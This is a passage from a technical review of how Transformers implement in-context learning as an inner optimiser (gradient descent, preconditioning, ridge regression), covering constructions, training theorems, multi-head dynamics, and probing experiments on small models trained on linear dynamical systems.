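With a starting parameter of zero, the values are scaled targets, so the sum has no visible error term. The errors become visible with a different start, such as Φ₀ = 0.25. The starting prediction is then 0.5, the errors on the two pairs are 2 and 1, and the layer adds 0.32 and 0.08 to reach 0.9, exactly as a gradient step would. The same weights also work at every position at once. At the 4, the only available pair is 8 → 4, so with a starting parameter of zero the layer predicts 0.04 × 32 = 1.28.

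The 2022 version records the gradient step differently. Each token holds an input and a target, and the layer subtracts from each target the change in prediction that the step produces. In the example, the targets 4 and 2 would shrink to 0.8 and 0.4. The test token's target starts at zero and ends as the negative of the prediction.

That paper also shows how a more ordinary Transformer could meet the assumptions. An attention layer can use positional encodings, vectors that mark each token's place, to assemble the joint tokens from separate ones. An MLP block before the attention layer can turn the inputs into nonlinear features, so that the gradient step fits a linear model to those features instead of the raw inputs.

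The construction is harder with softmax attention. For a small score a, eᵃ is close to 1 + a, so a softmax head computes the linear term plus an unwanted constant. A second head with the negated score can be subtracted to remove the constant. For a score of 0.1, e^0.1 − e^−0.1 is about 0.2, or twice the score. The result is approximate, and the approximation worsens as scores grow. In the paper's experiments, a single softmax head did not match the gradient step.

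### Why stacking the layers gives a biased algorithm

One way to take more steps is to stack more layers. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) prove that if every example can attend to every other, each linear layer takes one step of ordinary gradient descent, and with enough layers the predictions approach those of least squares.

Autoregressive models have a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Under the mask, every position has a parameter of its own. If the j-th pair has input xⱼ and target yⱼ, each layer changes its parameter wⱼ by

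wⱼ ← wⱼ + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵢxᵢ)xᵢ, with i running from 1 to j

The masked layer has wᵢ inside the sum, where ordinary gradient descent would have wⱼ. This is because the error stored at an earlier position is computed with that position's own parameter, which was fitted to fewer pairs.

In the sequence 8, 4, 2, the parameter after one layer is 0.32 at the first pair and 0.4 at the second. A second step of ordinary gradient descent would compute both errors with 0.4 and move to 0.48. The masked second layer computes the error on the first pair with 0.32, gets 1.44 instead of 0.8, and moves to 0.5312, which overshoots the least-squares answer of 0.5.

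More layers repair the damage here, where a multiplier of 0.5 fits both pairs exactly, but not for the sequence 8, 4, 4. Least squares gives a multiplier of 0.6 for the pairs 8 → 4 and 4 → 4, but the masked stack tends to 1.0 as layers are added. Ding and colleagues prove that the limit follows online gradient descent, which processes the pairs in order and adjusts the parameters after each. Its step size is 1/‖x‖², so each update fits the newest pair exactly. With a single parameter, that erases everything learned from earlier pairs. With many parameters, some of the earlier learning survives, but the steps never shrink, so the method is not guaranteed to reach the least-squares solution even with unlimited examples.

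In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues call the stacked algorithm biased and expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent. When no single rule fits all the pairs, the stacked algorithm also converges to a different answer from gradient descent as layers are added. The same problem affects clean data when examples are few. In noiseless 16-dimensional regression with 40 examples, Ding and colleagues found that the masked construction's squared error on new inputs stayed above 0.1, while the unmasked version's error kept falling with depth.

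They also trained 24-layer softmax Transformers on the same kind of problem. The masked models had an error of 0.016 and the unmasked ones 0.0025. Since training could have produced any weights, the gap suggests that the mask itself increases the error, though it does not show that the masked models used the biased algorithm.

### Preconditioning the current input

Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues avoids the bias by leaving the errors alone and transforming the current input. Suppose that the mesa-objective is the squared error plus a penalty of ‖Φ‖²/(2λ) on large parameters. The exact solution then predicts

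Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢ · A⁻¹sₜ), where A = Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ

This is the one-step formula with a starting parameter of zero and a step size of 1, except that the query is A⁻¹sₜ instead of sₜ. If earlier layers can prepare that query, a single gradient step in the last layer gives the exact answer. In the example without a penalty, A is 8² + 4² = 80. The prepared query is 2/80 = 0.025, and the last layer predicts 0.025 × 40 = 1.

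The layers approximate A⁻¹sₜ with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series:

A⁻¹s = s + (I − A)s + (I − A)²s + …

A layer adds one more term by replacing its current estimate x with s + (I − A)x. The only difficult part is Ax, which equals Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ · x) + x/λ. The sum is again linear attention, with the earlier elements as both keys and values and the current estimate as the query. The causal mask does not interfere with this computation, because no layer alters the elements used as keys and values.

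The series converges only if every eigenvalue of A lies between 0 and 2. (The eigenvalues are the factors by which A stretches vectors along its principal directions.) In the example A is 80, so each term is −79 times the last: 2, −158, 12,482 and so on. A step size α solves this problem. The layer instead computes

x ← x + α(s − Ax)

which converges if α times every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2. With α = 0.01, each layer leaves a fifth of the remaining error. Starting from an estimate of zero, the predictions run 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, towards 1.

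Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 passes through the parameters 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496, so it makes the same three predictions. In general, when the parameter starts at zero, k terms of the scaled series give the same output as k gradient steps on the penalised loss. The construction in Proposition 2 can therefore match multiple gradient steps under a causal mask, which stacked copies of the construction in Proposition 1 cannot do. This equivalence also means that we cannot tell from predictions alone whether a network updates its parameters repeatedly or transforms its input and then takes one step.

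When the context has fewer pairs than the input has dimensions, some eigenvalues of Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ are zero, so the matrix has no inverse. The penalty makes it invertible by adding 1/λ to every eigenvalue. Choosing α is harder because the weights fix it for all contexts, while the eigenvalues grow as the context gets longer. A value small enough for long contexts makes slow progress in short ones.

Von Oswald and colleagues propose a faster variant, Chebyshev iteration, which gives each layer its own step size and adds a multiple of the difference between the last two estimates, much like momentum. Separate step sizes suit a Transformer, whose layers already have separate weights. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, the best fixed α needs about 230 layers to reduce the worst-case error to 1% of its initial value, while Chebyshev iteration needs fewer than 30.

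### Building the solution one example at a time

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used a different construction for least squares. They showed that one layer of a standard decoder can copy entries between positions, multiply, divide or apply a linear map, and they chained these operations together. A fixed number of layers can take one gradient step on a single example with a hidden vector of size proportional to the input dimension, d, or carry out one exact update of ridge regression with a size proportional to d².

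The exact update uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which revises a matrix's inverse after each new example without inverting the whole matrix again. For single numbers, the inverse is a reciprocal. With a penalty of 1, this reciprocal goes from 1 to 1/65 after the pair 8 → 4 and to 1/81 after 4 → 2, which gives a multiplier of 40/81, or about 0.49. The depth of this construction grows with the number of examples, while that of Proposition 2 depends on how widely the eigenvalues are spread.

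Akyürek and colleagues also trained decoders on noiseless regression prompts. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. In eight-dimensional problems, a hidden size of 16 was enough for predictions close to ridge regression. The matrix in the exact construction has 64 entries, so the trained models evidently used a more compact method.

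The networks' internals also partly resembled the constructions. Probes could read the sums of input-target products from around layer 7 and the least-squares parameters from around layer 12, the order expected from both constructions. But nonlinear probes recovered these quantities better than linear ones, whereas the constructions store them in a form that a linear probe could read.

### Several estimators in one network

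*Transformers as Statisticians* extends the method to networks with several learners. Its attention layers replace the softmax with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and divide the result by the context length. As in Proposition 1, one layer takes one gradient step. For the squared error, the step requires wx − y. A few heads can compute this exactly, because any number a equals ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). Other losses need more heads, because sums of ReLUs only approximate their slopes. For the lasso, a form of least squares that pushes many parameters to exactly zero, the MLP blocks perform the extra operation that removes small parameters.

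For ridge regression, the paper also bounds the number of layers at about 2κ ln(1/δ). Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue after adding the penalty, and δ is the permitted error as a fraction of the largest prediction. For κ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the full formula gives 94 layers. The trained models in the paper have only 12, so they are unlikely to run this exact construction on problems this badly conditioned.

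One way for the network to choose among its estimators is to test the data first. To decide between classification and regression, an attention layer scores each target and averages the scores. The score is 1 if the target is exactly 0 or 1, falls linearly to zero within a small distance of either value, and is zero elsewhere. Each of the two peaks is a sum of three ReLUs, so six heads are enough. The theorem covers prompts whose targets are all 0 or 1 and prompts with few targets near those values. It gives no guarantee for prompts in between, which would best show how the network chooses.

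In the other mechanism, the network divides the context into a training part and a validation part, runs K estimators on the training part, and measures each one's average error on the validation part. Three more layers then combine the estimators' outputs. Suppose the training pairs are 1 → 2 and 2 → 5, and the estimators are ridge regressions with penalties of 0, 1 and 10 on the squared parameter. Their multipliers are 12/5, 12/6 and 12/15, or 2.4, 2.0 and 0.8. If the validation pair is 1 → 2.4, the squared errors are 0, 0.16 and 2.56, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the network uses only the first estimator. If the pair is 1 → 2.2, the first two estimators have equal errors of 0.04. The theorem then guarantees only that the output is some weighted average of their predictions, which for an input of 3 could be anything from 6.0 to 7.2.

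This construction selects one estimator when it clearly wins and mixes several when they are nearly tied, so it doesn't fit cleanly under either the selection hypothesis or the mixture hypothesis. It runs all K estimators on every prompt, using a number of heads proportional to K, so removing a losing estimator's heads would not change the output for that prompt.

The paper applies the mechanism to linear data whose noise level varies from prompt to prompt. The Bayes-optimal predictor here is a mixture of ridge regressions, one for each noise level, with weights that depend on the context in a complicated way. The constructed network doesn't compute those weights, yet its expected loss is within order (log K / N)^(1/3) of the optimum when the number of examples, N, and the input dimension are large enough. The bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes eight times as many examples, but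 it shows that a network can make nearly optimal predictions without computing the optimal mixture.

The researchers then trained 12-layer Transformers on prompts with 20-dimensional inputs. Models trained on only one kind of task matched the best standard method on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, regression with few nonzero parameters, the model beat least squares but matched the lasso only for some penalty settings. Models trained on a mixture of tasks came close to the best method for each. One such model handled both regression and classification, while models trained on either task alone did poorly on the other.

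The result also held for GPT-2-style models with a causal mask, which predicted at every position. On data with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, one such model nearly matched the best ridge regression for each level. It also did better across the two levels than ridge regression with any single penalty, so it must have adapted its method to the context. But its predictions alone cannot show whether it selected one penalty, averaged several ridge regressions, or estimated the noise and adjusted a single fit. *Transformers as Statisticians* describes the models as performing selection "to some extent" and leaves their internal workings to future research.

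### What existence proofs leave open

The earlier constructions need particular weights, which training may never find. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) raises this objection, noting that training is a non-convex problem, so gradient descent can settle at a suboptimal point.

*Transformers as Statisticians* includes theorems about pretraining, but they do not show that training produces the constructed algorithms. They concern the network with the lowest average loss on n training prompts, among all networks up to a given size. Its loss on new prompts exceeds the lowest possible for that size by at most an amount of order 1/√n. The theorems assume that training reaches this network, and they do not restrict how it computes its predictions, so it could meet this bound without containing any of the constructed algorithms.

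Proving that suitable weights exist also doesn't show which algorithm a trained Transformer uses. Such weights exist for gradient steps, for preconditioned inputs and for Sherman–Morrison updates, and all three can approach the same least-squares answer. They also exist for a small lookup table, which is not an inner learner. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained Transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

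Even a network that had learned the one-step construction would probably not have the exact matrices given above. As von Oswald and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper, multiplying PW_v by any nonzero number and dividing W_kᵀW_q by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Many different sets of matrices also have the same two products. Anyone who compares trained weights with the construction must therefore compare the products and correct for their scale.

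## Proofs about training: which inner learner the outer loss produces

Some theorems about training identify a global minimum of the loss, meaning weights that give the lowest possible loss. Others show that training reaches such a minimum, usually by replacing gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the step size approaches zero. The theorems in this section use the loss averaged over every prompt the data source could generate, so the network in effect trains on unlimited data.

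### Regression prompts

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, located the minimum for one head of linear attention. In their prompts, the inputs and the coefficients of the hidden rule come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the targets contain noise. At every global minimum, the layer predicts

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

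which is one gradient step from zero with step size η. Their proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the rule that the layer infers and the ridge-regression rule, which is Bayes-optimal for these data. The layer cannot match ridge regression exactly, because that requires a matrix inverse and the layer can only add up products of token entries. The loss thus rewards ridge regression, and one gradient step is the closest approximation that such a layer can compute.

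The architecture constrains the learner so strongly that quite different targets can lead to the same one. Mahankali and colleagues proved that when a neural network with random Gaussian weights generates the targets, the layer that minimises the training loss still takes one gradient descent step on a linear regression problem.

The inputs have more influence. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* covers noiseless prompts whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. At the minimum, the layer takes one step from zero on the average squared error, but with a separate step size for each direction. With n examples, the step size for a direction in which the inputs have variance vᵢ is

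1 / [((n + 1)/n)vᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ vₖ]

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, with variances 4 and 1. With ten examples, the step sizes are 0.20 and 0.63. With many examples, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. Like the penalty in ridge regression, the smaller steps for short prompts help prevent overfitting.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, show why this rescaling is necessary. On a long prompt, a plain step of size 1 estimates each coefficient as its true value times the variance of its input, so a coefficient of 3 on the first coordinate would come out as 12. They also prove that gradient flow from a suitable random initialisation converges to the global minimum, although the loss is non-convex.

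However, the learned step sizes are fixed in the weights and cannot adjust to the prompt. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 in a new prompt, the layer still multiplies by 0.25 and estimates 0.75 instead of 3. Least squares avoids this error because it uses the variances in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved that the trained layer does not tolerate such shifts, and it remained brittle even after training on prompts with varied input distributions. In their experiments, large nonlinear Transformers coped better with these shifts, so those models probably learned something other than one step with a fixed preconditioner.

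The results for deeper networks are weaker. For two layers, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* identifies the global minimum only after fixing most of the weights and requiring the remaining matrices to be symmetric. At that minimum, the network takes two gradient descent steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate. For any number of layers, the paper proves only that repeated preconditioned steps correspond to certain critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero. These points may not be minima, and training may not end at them. Experiments with three layers did produce weights with the predicted structure, and the loss at the predicted critical points was close to zero.

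### One step of gradient descent from next-element prediction

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied training on plain sequences. The sequences follow the rule

xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W = diag(λ₁, …, λ_d) and every |λⱼ| = 1

The λⱼ are complex numbers of modulus 1, so each coordinate keeps its size and turns by a constant angle at every step. Each sequence has its own random angles, which the model must infer. Each token holds an empty slot, the current element and the previous element, so the researchers have already done the token binding. The network is one layer of linear causal attention that divides its sum by the number of available pairs, t − 1. The training loss is half the squared error, summed over positions.

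Training starts with all the relevant weights at zero except the two blocks that the one-step construction uses, which start as multiples a and b of the identity matrix. The other weights are free to change, but Zheng and colleagues proved that they stay at zero under a condition on the first element, x₁. Roughly, any product of its coordinates must average to zero if one of them appears only to the first power. This holds whenever the coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments, such as a Gaussian.

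Only a and b then change, and they follow gradient flow on a much simpler function:

(c₂ − c₁ab)² / (2c₁)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the data. The function is non-convex, but gradient flow still reaches its minimum, where ab = c₂/c₁. Written out for training sequences of length T, this is

ab = κ₁ / [κ₂ + κ₃ × (1/(T − 2)) Σₜ 1/(t − 1)], with t running from 2 to T − 1

κ₁ and κ₂ are the averages of the fourth and sixth powers of a coordinate of x₁. The κ₃ term comes from interference between coordinates and fades as sequences get longer. At this endpoint, the layer takes one gradient step from W = 0 on ½ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ₊₁ − Wxᵢ‖², with step size ab/(t − 1). Training on next-element prediction therefore produces the mechanism that von Oswald and colleagues had built by hand.

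The resulting learner is often a poor predictor. Suppose the sequences are one-dimensional and start from a standard Gaussian value. Then κ₁ = 3, κ₂ = 15 and ab = 0.2, and the prediction is the correct next element multiplied by 0.2 times the square of the starting value. If the rule is "multiply by −1", the layer continues 1, −1, 1 with −0.2 instead of −1, and 3, −3, 3 with −5.4 instead of −3. Zheng and colleagues proved that with long training sequences, the average ratio of prediction to truth is 1/5 for Gaussian starts in any number of dimensions. A longer test context does not improve this ratio.

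No single step size suits all these sequences. Those with large starting values contribute most to the squared error and need a small step, so training produces a step that is too small for most of the others. Regression prompts avoid this problem because each input is a new draw, so the average squared input is about the same in every long prompt. Here, every element is a rotated copy of the first, so the average depends on the starting value. Least squares would divide by that average and find the correct rule.

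Zheng and colleagues also identified exactly when the trained layer does recover the sequence. In addition to the first condition, the starting distribution must satisfy

(κ₁/κ₂) × (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ xₜxₜ* x_T → x_T

as the test context grows, for every start and every W (T is now the length of the test context, t runs from 1 to T − 1, and xₜ* is the conjugate transpose of xₜ). This stronger moment condition is both necessary and sufficient. It requires all the non-zero coordinates to start at the same distance from zero, which rules out the Gaussian and most other common distributions. One distribution that qualifies places a single non-zero value, c or −c, in a random coordinate. The ratio κ₁/κ₂ is then 1/c², which cancels the factor of c² from the average.

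### When the result is not plain gradient descent

The first condition affects the form of the learner as well as its step size. If every sequence starts from a vector of ones, products of different coordinates of x₁ no longer average to zero, and some off-diagonal weights receive a non-zero gradient even when the network has exactly the one-step form. Training therefore cannot converge to that form, and the trained layer does not perform a plain gradient step. Zheng and colleagues proved this without assuming the special initialisation. When they manually blocked the off-diagonal gradients, training again produced the one-step form.

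The proof covers only this starting vector, but it shows that the sequence loss alone does not guarantee plain gradient descent. It does not establish which solution unrestricted training reaches. In simulations with five-dimensional sequences, the two important blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a kind of preconditioned gradient descent, but they have not proved it. Their interpretation would agree with the theorems on regression prompts.

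Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, had already analysed the loss for sequences that start from ones. They assumed that the possible matrices W commute, so the order of multiplication does not matter, and they restricted the trained blocks to multiples of the identity. Under these assumptions, the layer that minimises the loss takes one gradient step from zero. Their layer does not divide by the context length, so it uses the same step size at every position. For long sequences this step size approaches 3/(2T), where T is the maximum length. The predictions are therefore too small early in the sequence, about right two-thirds of the way through, and about 1.5 times the correct value at the end.

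Sander and colleagues then removed the token binding, so each token contained only the current element. They gave the layer several heads with diagonal matrices and a trainable weight for each pair of positions, and read its prediction from the second-to-last position. When the angles are independent, every solution with zero loss uses only the last two elements, finding the angle between them in each coordinate and rotating the last element by that angle. If a coordinate points to 60° and then to 90°, the layer predicts 120°.

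This formula gives the hidden rule exactly and uses none of the earlier evidence. It works because the data contain no noise and each coordinate always has size 1. The sequences follow the same kind of rule as before, and the outer loss is still the squared error of the next element. The best inner procedure changed from a gradient step to a closed formula because the tokens and the attention layer changed.

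### What several heads learn

The angle formula needs at least as many heads as there are independent coordinates. In the simplest solution, each head handles one coordinate, and any extra heads are useless. Sander and colleagues describe this as orthogonality between heads, but orthogonality does not require one head per coordinate. If the rows of A and B contain the heads' weights, the theorem requires only that BᵀA be a multiple of the identity. With two heads, A = B = I gives each head its own coordinate. Rotating the rows of both matrices by 45° makes each head act on both coordinates without changing the predictions.

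Training can favour a cleaner division of tasks among heads. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyses one layer of softmax attention on prompts that pose several regression tasks at once. After a fixed rotation of the data, each task has its own input coordinates and its own output. The network has at least as many heads as tasks. Its initial weights are small and already aligned with the tasks, and for each task one head starts with a clear lead over the others.

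For a given task, let μ be a head's output weight and ω the strength with which it compares inputs on that task's coordinates. Stars mark the leading head. Early in training,

d/dt log(μ*/μ) ≈ s·k(ω* − ω)

d/dt log(ω*/ω) ≈ (s/√m)(μ* − μ)

where s is the strength of the task's signal, k is its number of coordinates and m is the width of a head. A lead in μ produces a lead in ω, which then increases the lead in μ. The loss falls slowly while these leads build up, drops suddenly as each task comes under the control of one head, and then levels off. The initial weights determine which head takes which task.

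Dividing the tasks among heads improves the predictions. For three equal tasks with 30 input coordinates and 100 noiseless examples, Chen and colleagues' approximate formulas give three heads 21% of the loss from always predicting zero. The best single head has 45%, because it must handle all three tasks. As prompts get longer, the single head's loss approaches three times that of the three heads. Several heads also help with a single task. In *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) proved that with D examples the error falls in proportion to 1/D for one head or several, but the constant is smaller with several.

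The attention heads that Chen and colleagues study are separate learners in a limited sense. Each fits its own task, and removing one should harm mainly that task. But they all predict the same way, by averaging the targets in the prompt, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the new one. Every head runs on every prompt and predicts a different output, so the heads compete only during training, and the network neither selects among rival predictions nor averages them.

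Inner learners are harder to count when several heads share a single task. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* describes one-layer softmax models trained from ordinary random weights on five-dimensional regression with 40 examples per prompt. In a two-head model, one head gave more weight to examples similar to the new input, and the other gave more weight to dissimilar ones. Their output weights were about 3.5 and −3.5, so the network subtracted one weighted average from the other. This removes the unwanted constant in the softmax, as in the hand-built version, and leaves approximately one gradient step. The heads' attention weights were about 0.13 and −0.13, which implies a step size of about 2 × 3.5 × 0.13 = 0.91. The formula for linear attention gives 0.87 for noiseless prompts of this size.

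A four-head model learned almost the same predictor. It had one positive head, two negative heads that shared the opposite role, and one head that did nothing. Each active head is a simple learner that predicts from a weighted average of the targets, but together they carry out one gradient step. Whether the model contains three learners or one therefore depends on whether we count the active heads or the function they compute together.

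When the same paper's models learned several tasks at once and had plenty of heads, they developed distinct attention patterns for different tasks, which amounted to taking several preconditioned gradient steps in parallel. In models with fewer heads, individual heads served more than one task. This sharing is consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof, because the proof assumes initial weights that already match the structure of the tasks.

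### What idealised models can show

These theorems show that a loss with no term for learning can still produce a learner. They also predict exact weights and step sizes, which researchers can check in trained networks. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* defends the simplified setting by citing work in which standard optimisers behaved much the same on shallow linear Transformers as on practical ones trained on language. This similarity makes it reasonable to use linear models to study how training proceeds, but it is weaker evidence about which algorithm training finds, because a larger model can represent many algorithms that a single linear layer cannot.

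Depth matters even in small experiments. Sander and colleagues stacked linear attention layers with layer normalisation and compared them with the same number of well-tuned gradient steps. The first few layers were competitive, but beyond three layers, gradient descent had an error orders of magnitude lower. A full Transformer with softmax and MLP blocks did better than gradient descent. However, in their experiments on commuting rules without token binding, softmax prevented the model from learning the rule.

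The evidence linking these results to language is weak. To test whether a linear rule could describe text, Sander and colleagues fitted one to each five-token passage of *Moby Dick*, using GPT-2's token vectors. After they shuffled the tokens, about four times as many passages had a noticeable fitting error. But a linear rule with more than a thousand dimensions can fit almost any five tokens exactly, and the errors arise mainly when a token repeats with different neighbours. The test shows that shuffling makes such conflicts more common, but it doesn't show that text follows a linear rule.

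The theorems also provide little evidence about whether a network would contain one learner or several. A single linear head cannot implement a second method or a gate, so its training cannot favour a single learner over a mixture. The multi-head results allow more components, but the data require only one kind of fit. Retrieval would also be of little use, because the rules come from continuous distributions and almost never repeat. If the training data contained only ten rules, a large enough network could store them all, and none of these proofs determines whether it would still learn to fit new ones.

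## Dissecting small Transformers trained to predict dynamical systems

The theorems about training cover one or a few layers of simplified attention. To find out what deeper networks learn, von Oswald and colleagues trained Transformers with up to seven layers on artificial sequences and examined their weights and activations. Their 2023 study, revised in 2024, is the main evidence that next-element prediction can produce a mesa-optimiser in a network of this depth.

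### The sequences

In the simplest experiments, each sequence follows a linear rule with some Gaussian noise:

sₜ₊₁ = W*sₜ + εₜ

The state sₜ usually has 10 coordinates, and a sequence usually has 50 elements. W* is a random orthogonal matrix, so it can rotate or reflect the state but not change its length. The researchers drew a new W* for every sequence. If every sequence had used the same matrix, training could have stored it in the weights, leaving the network nothing to learn from the context.

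Other experiments hide part of the state. The hidden state has 15 coordinates and follows a linear rule, but the network receives only five numbers at each step. One observation is then not enough to predict the next. Suppose a point moves around a circle in steps of 60° and the network sees only its horizontal coordinate:

1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1

The value 0.5 is followed by −0.5 the first time and by 1 the second time. But each element equals the previous one minus the one before that, so a linear rule works again if its input contains the two most recent elements. The paper proves more generally that, with Gaussian noise, the maximum-likelihood prediction of the next observation is a linear function of several recent observations joined into one vector.

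In the nonlinear experiments, a fixed MLP transforms the state before the matrix acts on it:

sₜ₊₁ = W* MLP*(sₜ) + εₜ

The matrix is new for each sequence, but MLP* stays the same. A network can therefore learn MLP* during training, store it in its own MLP blocks, and fit only the matrix from the context.

All three problems thus reduce to least squares once the network has prepared suitable inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a talk about the work, von Oswald (2023) calls the prepared pairs a "mesa-dataset", which a network can build by sliding a window along the sequence. The standard solution is recursive least squares, which updates the fit with each new pair.

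### How the first layer builds training pairs

The most realistic networks for the linear task have seven softmax attention layers with four heads each. Each input token contains one raw element, so the networks must bind tokens themselves. Von Oswald and colleagues tested for this binding in three ways.

They averaged the first layer's attention maps over many sequences and found that its heads attended to the current and previous positions, regardless of which elements were there. Linear probes could read the previous element from the layer's output. They also measured how strongly that output responds to a small change in each input element, and found that it depended mostly on the current and previous ones. Networks with MLP blocks and layer normalisation showed the same copying pattern.

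In the partly observed task, the first layer gathered several earlier elements instead of one, as the theory requires. Probe results for these elements became clearer as the researchers widened the network's internal vectors from 5 to 80 dimensions. This is plausible because the layer needs 25 dimensions to separately store five observations of five numbers each.

In earlier experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on regression prompts in which inputs and targets occupied alternating tokens. The network's error stayed high for thousands of training steps, then dropped to the error of one step of gradient descent. Shortly before the drop, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. Training took about ten times as long as when each token contained both an input and its target. It failed when the first layer used linear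 attention, which suggests that copying from a neighbouring token needs the sharply focused attention that softmax allows.

The sensitivity test is more informative than the probes because it shows that the previous element affects the layer's output, not just that it can be read from it. The proposed mesa-optimiser requires token binding, but an induction head also begins by copying the previous token, so token binding alone does not show what later layers do with the pairs.

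### One linear layer and one gradient step

To study the fitting stage separately, von Oswald and colleagues used tokens that already contained the current and previous elements. They trained a single two-head linear attention layer and compared it with one gradient step on the squared error over the context.

The trained matrices had a simple form. Each was divided into blocks, and the important blocks were close to multiples of the identity matrix. Apart from a trained multiple of the current element, the layer's prediction was therefore close to Asₜ + Bsₜ₋₁, where

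A = Σᵢ (a₁sᵢsᵢᵀ + a₂sᵢ₋₁sᵢᵀ + a₃sᵢsᵢ₋₁ᵀ + a₄sᵢ₋₁sᵢ₋₁ᵀ)

and B has the same form with its own four coefficients. The a₃ term multiplies each target by its input, which is all that a gradient step from zero requires. The a₄ term appears when the step starts from a multiple of the identity instead. Across five training runs, a₃ had a size of about 0.033, and no other coefficient exceeded 0.0063. Two heads worked better than one because a single head cannot set all these coefficients independently. Further heads brought no improvement.

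The researchers then removed terms from the formula. Averaged over the five runs, the trained layer had a loss of 0.893, and the best single gradient step had 0.910. Keeping only the a₃ and a₄ terms gave 0.912, while removing only those two gave 1.738. The gradient step therefore accounts for nearly all of the layer's performance, though the small remaining terms help slightly.

A further test averaged the trained layer's matrix products with those of the hand-built gradient step. Averaging two networks that solve a task in different ways usually produces a poor network, but this average performed as well as the trained layer. This is strong evidence that the two use the same algorithm, because the test compares their weights directly and the layer has little room for a different computation.

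The learned algorithm is still poor. As the context grows, its error falls and then rises again, because one fixed step size cannot suit both short and long contexts.

In a control experiment where every sequence followed the same fixed matrix W*, one trained layer did much better than a gradient step, and its weights were less structured and harder to interpret. Both results would be expected if the layer had stored W*. Training linear attention therefore does not produce gradient descent on every sequence task.

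### Six layers with 16 numbers per head

In the network with six linear layers, tokens had 40 dimensions, so the two matrix products describing each head contained 3,200 numbers in total. These products also consisted of blocks close to multiples of the identity. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each important block with a single number, its average diagonal entry, and set the rest to zero. This left 16 numbers per head, or 384 for the whole network instead of 76,800.

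The compressed network described the trained one well. When the researchers averaged the two sets of weight products, the loss hardly changed. They repeated the comparison throughout training, with five initialisations.

The compression shows that the network uses a compact rule but doesn't identify the rule. The original version of the paper calls the compressed expression "convoluted" and hard to interpret as an optimisation algorithm. The expression's 16 numbers per head can represent gradient steps, preconditioning or many combinations of the two.

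Symmetry may also explain part of the result. The starting states and the matrices have no preferred direction, so rotating all the data gives an equally likely set of sequences. A linear attention layer that treats every direction alike must have blocks that are multiples of the identity, and a network could have such blocks without running an optimiser.

### Probes for the target and the preconditioned input

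Because the weights of the deeper networks were hard to interpret, the researchers turned to linear probes. They fitted a separate probe at each layer and position for two quantities. One was the next element, sₜ₊₁. The other was the preconditioned input,

(Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ

where the sum covers the elements before sₜ. Given this vector, one gradient step produces the regularised least-squares prediction.

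If each layer takes a gradient step, the probe for the next element should improve steadily with depth. If the early layers only precondition the input and the last layer takes the step, the probe for the preconditioned input should improve first, and the probe for the next element should improve suddenly at the last layer.

In the six-layer linear networks, both probes improved from layer to layer and with longer contexts. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that training found a hybrid, which reduces the prediction error at each layer while also making the remaining problem easier. Their regression-prompt experiments had already pointed in this direction. Five-layer linear networks did better than five plain gradient steps, but they closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. At every layer, this method also replaces each input x with

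x − γ(Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)x

For a suitable γ, the change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which is a form of preconditioning. Tuning only ten numbers, a step size and a value of γ for each layer, made the predictions agree almost perfectly. But averaging the weights with hand-built ones increased the loss.

The seven-layer softmax networks, which had to bind their own tokens, looked more like the two-stage algorithm. The preconditioned input became easier to decode through the early layers, while the probe for the next element improved sharply at the last layer. The same probes improved with depth in the partly observed and nonlinear tasks, where the researchers replaced sₜ with five joined observations and MLP*(sₜ), respectively.

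The probe for the preconditioned input is better evidence than the probe for the next element. Training forces the last layer to contain a good prediction of the next element, and every layer adds to the same running total, so a network that built its prediction gradually by almost any method could show steady improvement on the next-element probe. The preconditioned input is a more specific test because the training loss doesn't include it and its formula contains a matrix inverse. It also doesn't appear automatically. In the fixed-matrix control, which used six-layer networks trained on one W*, the probe decoded it only weakly and barely improved with depth.

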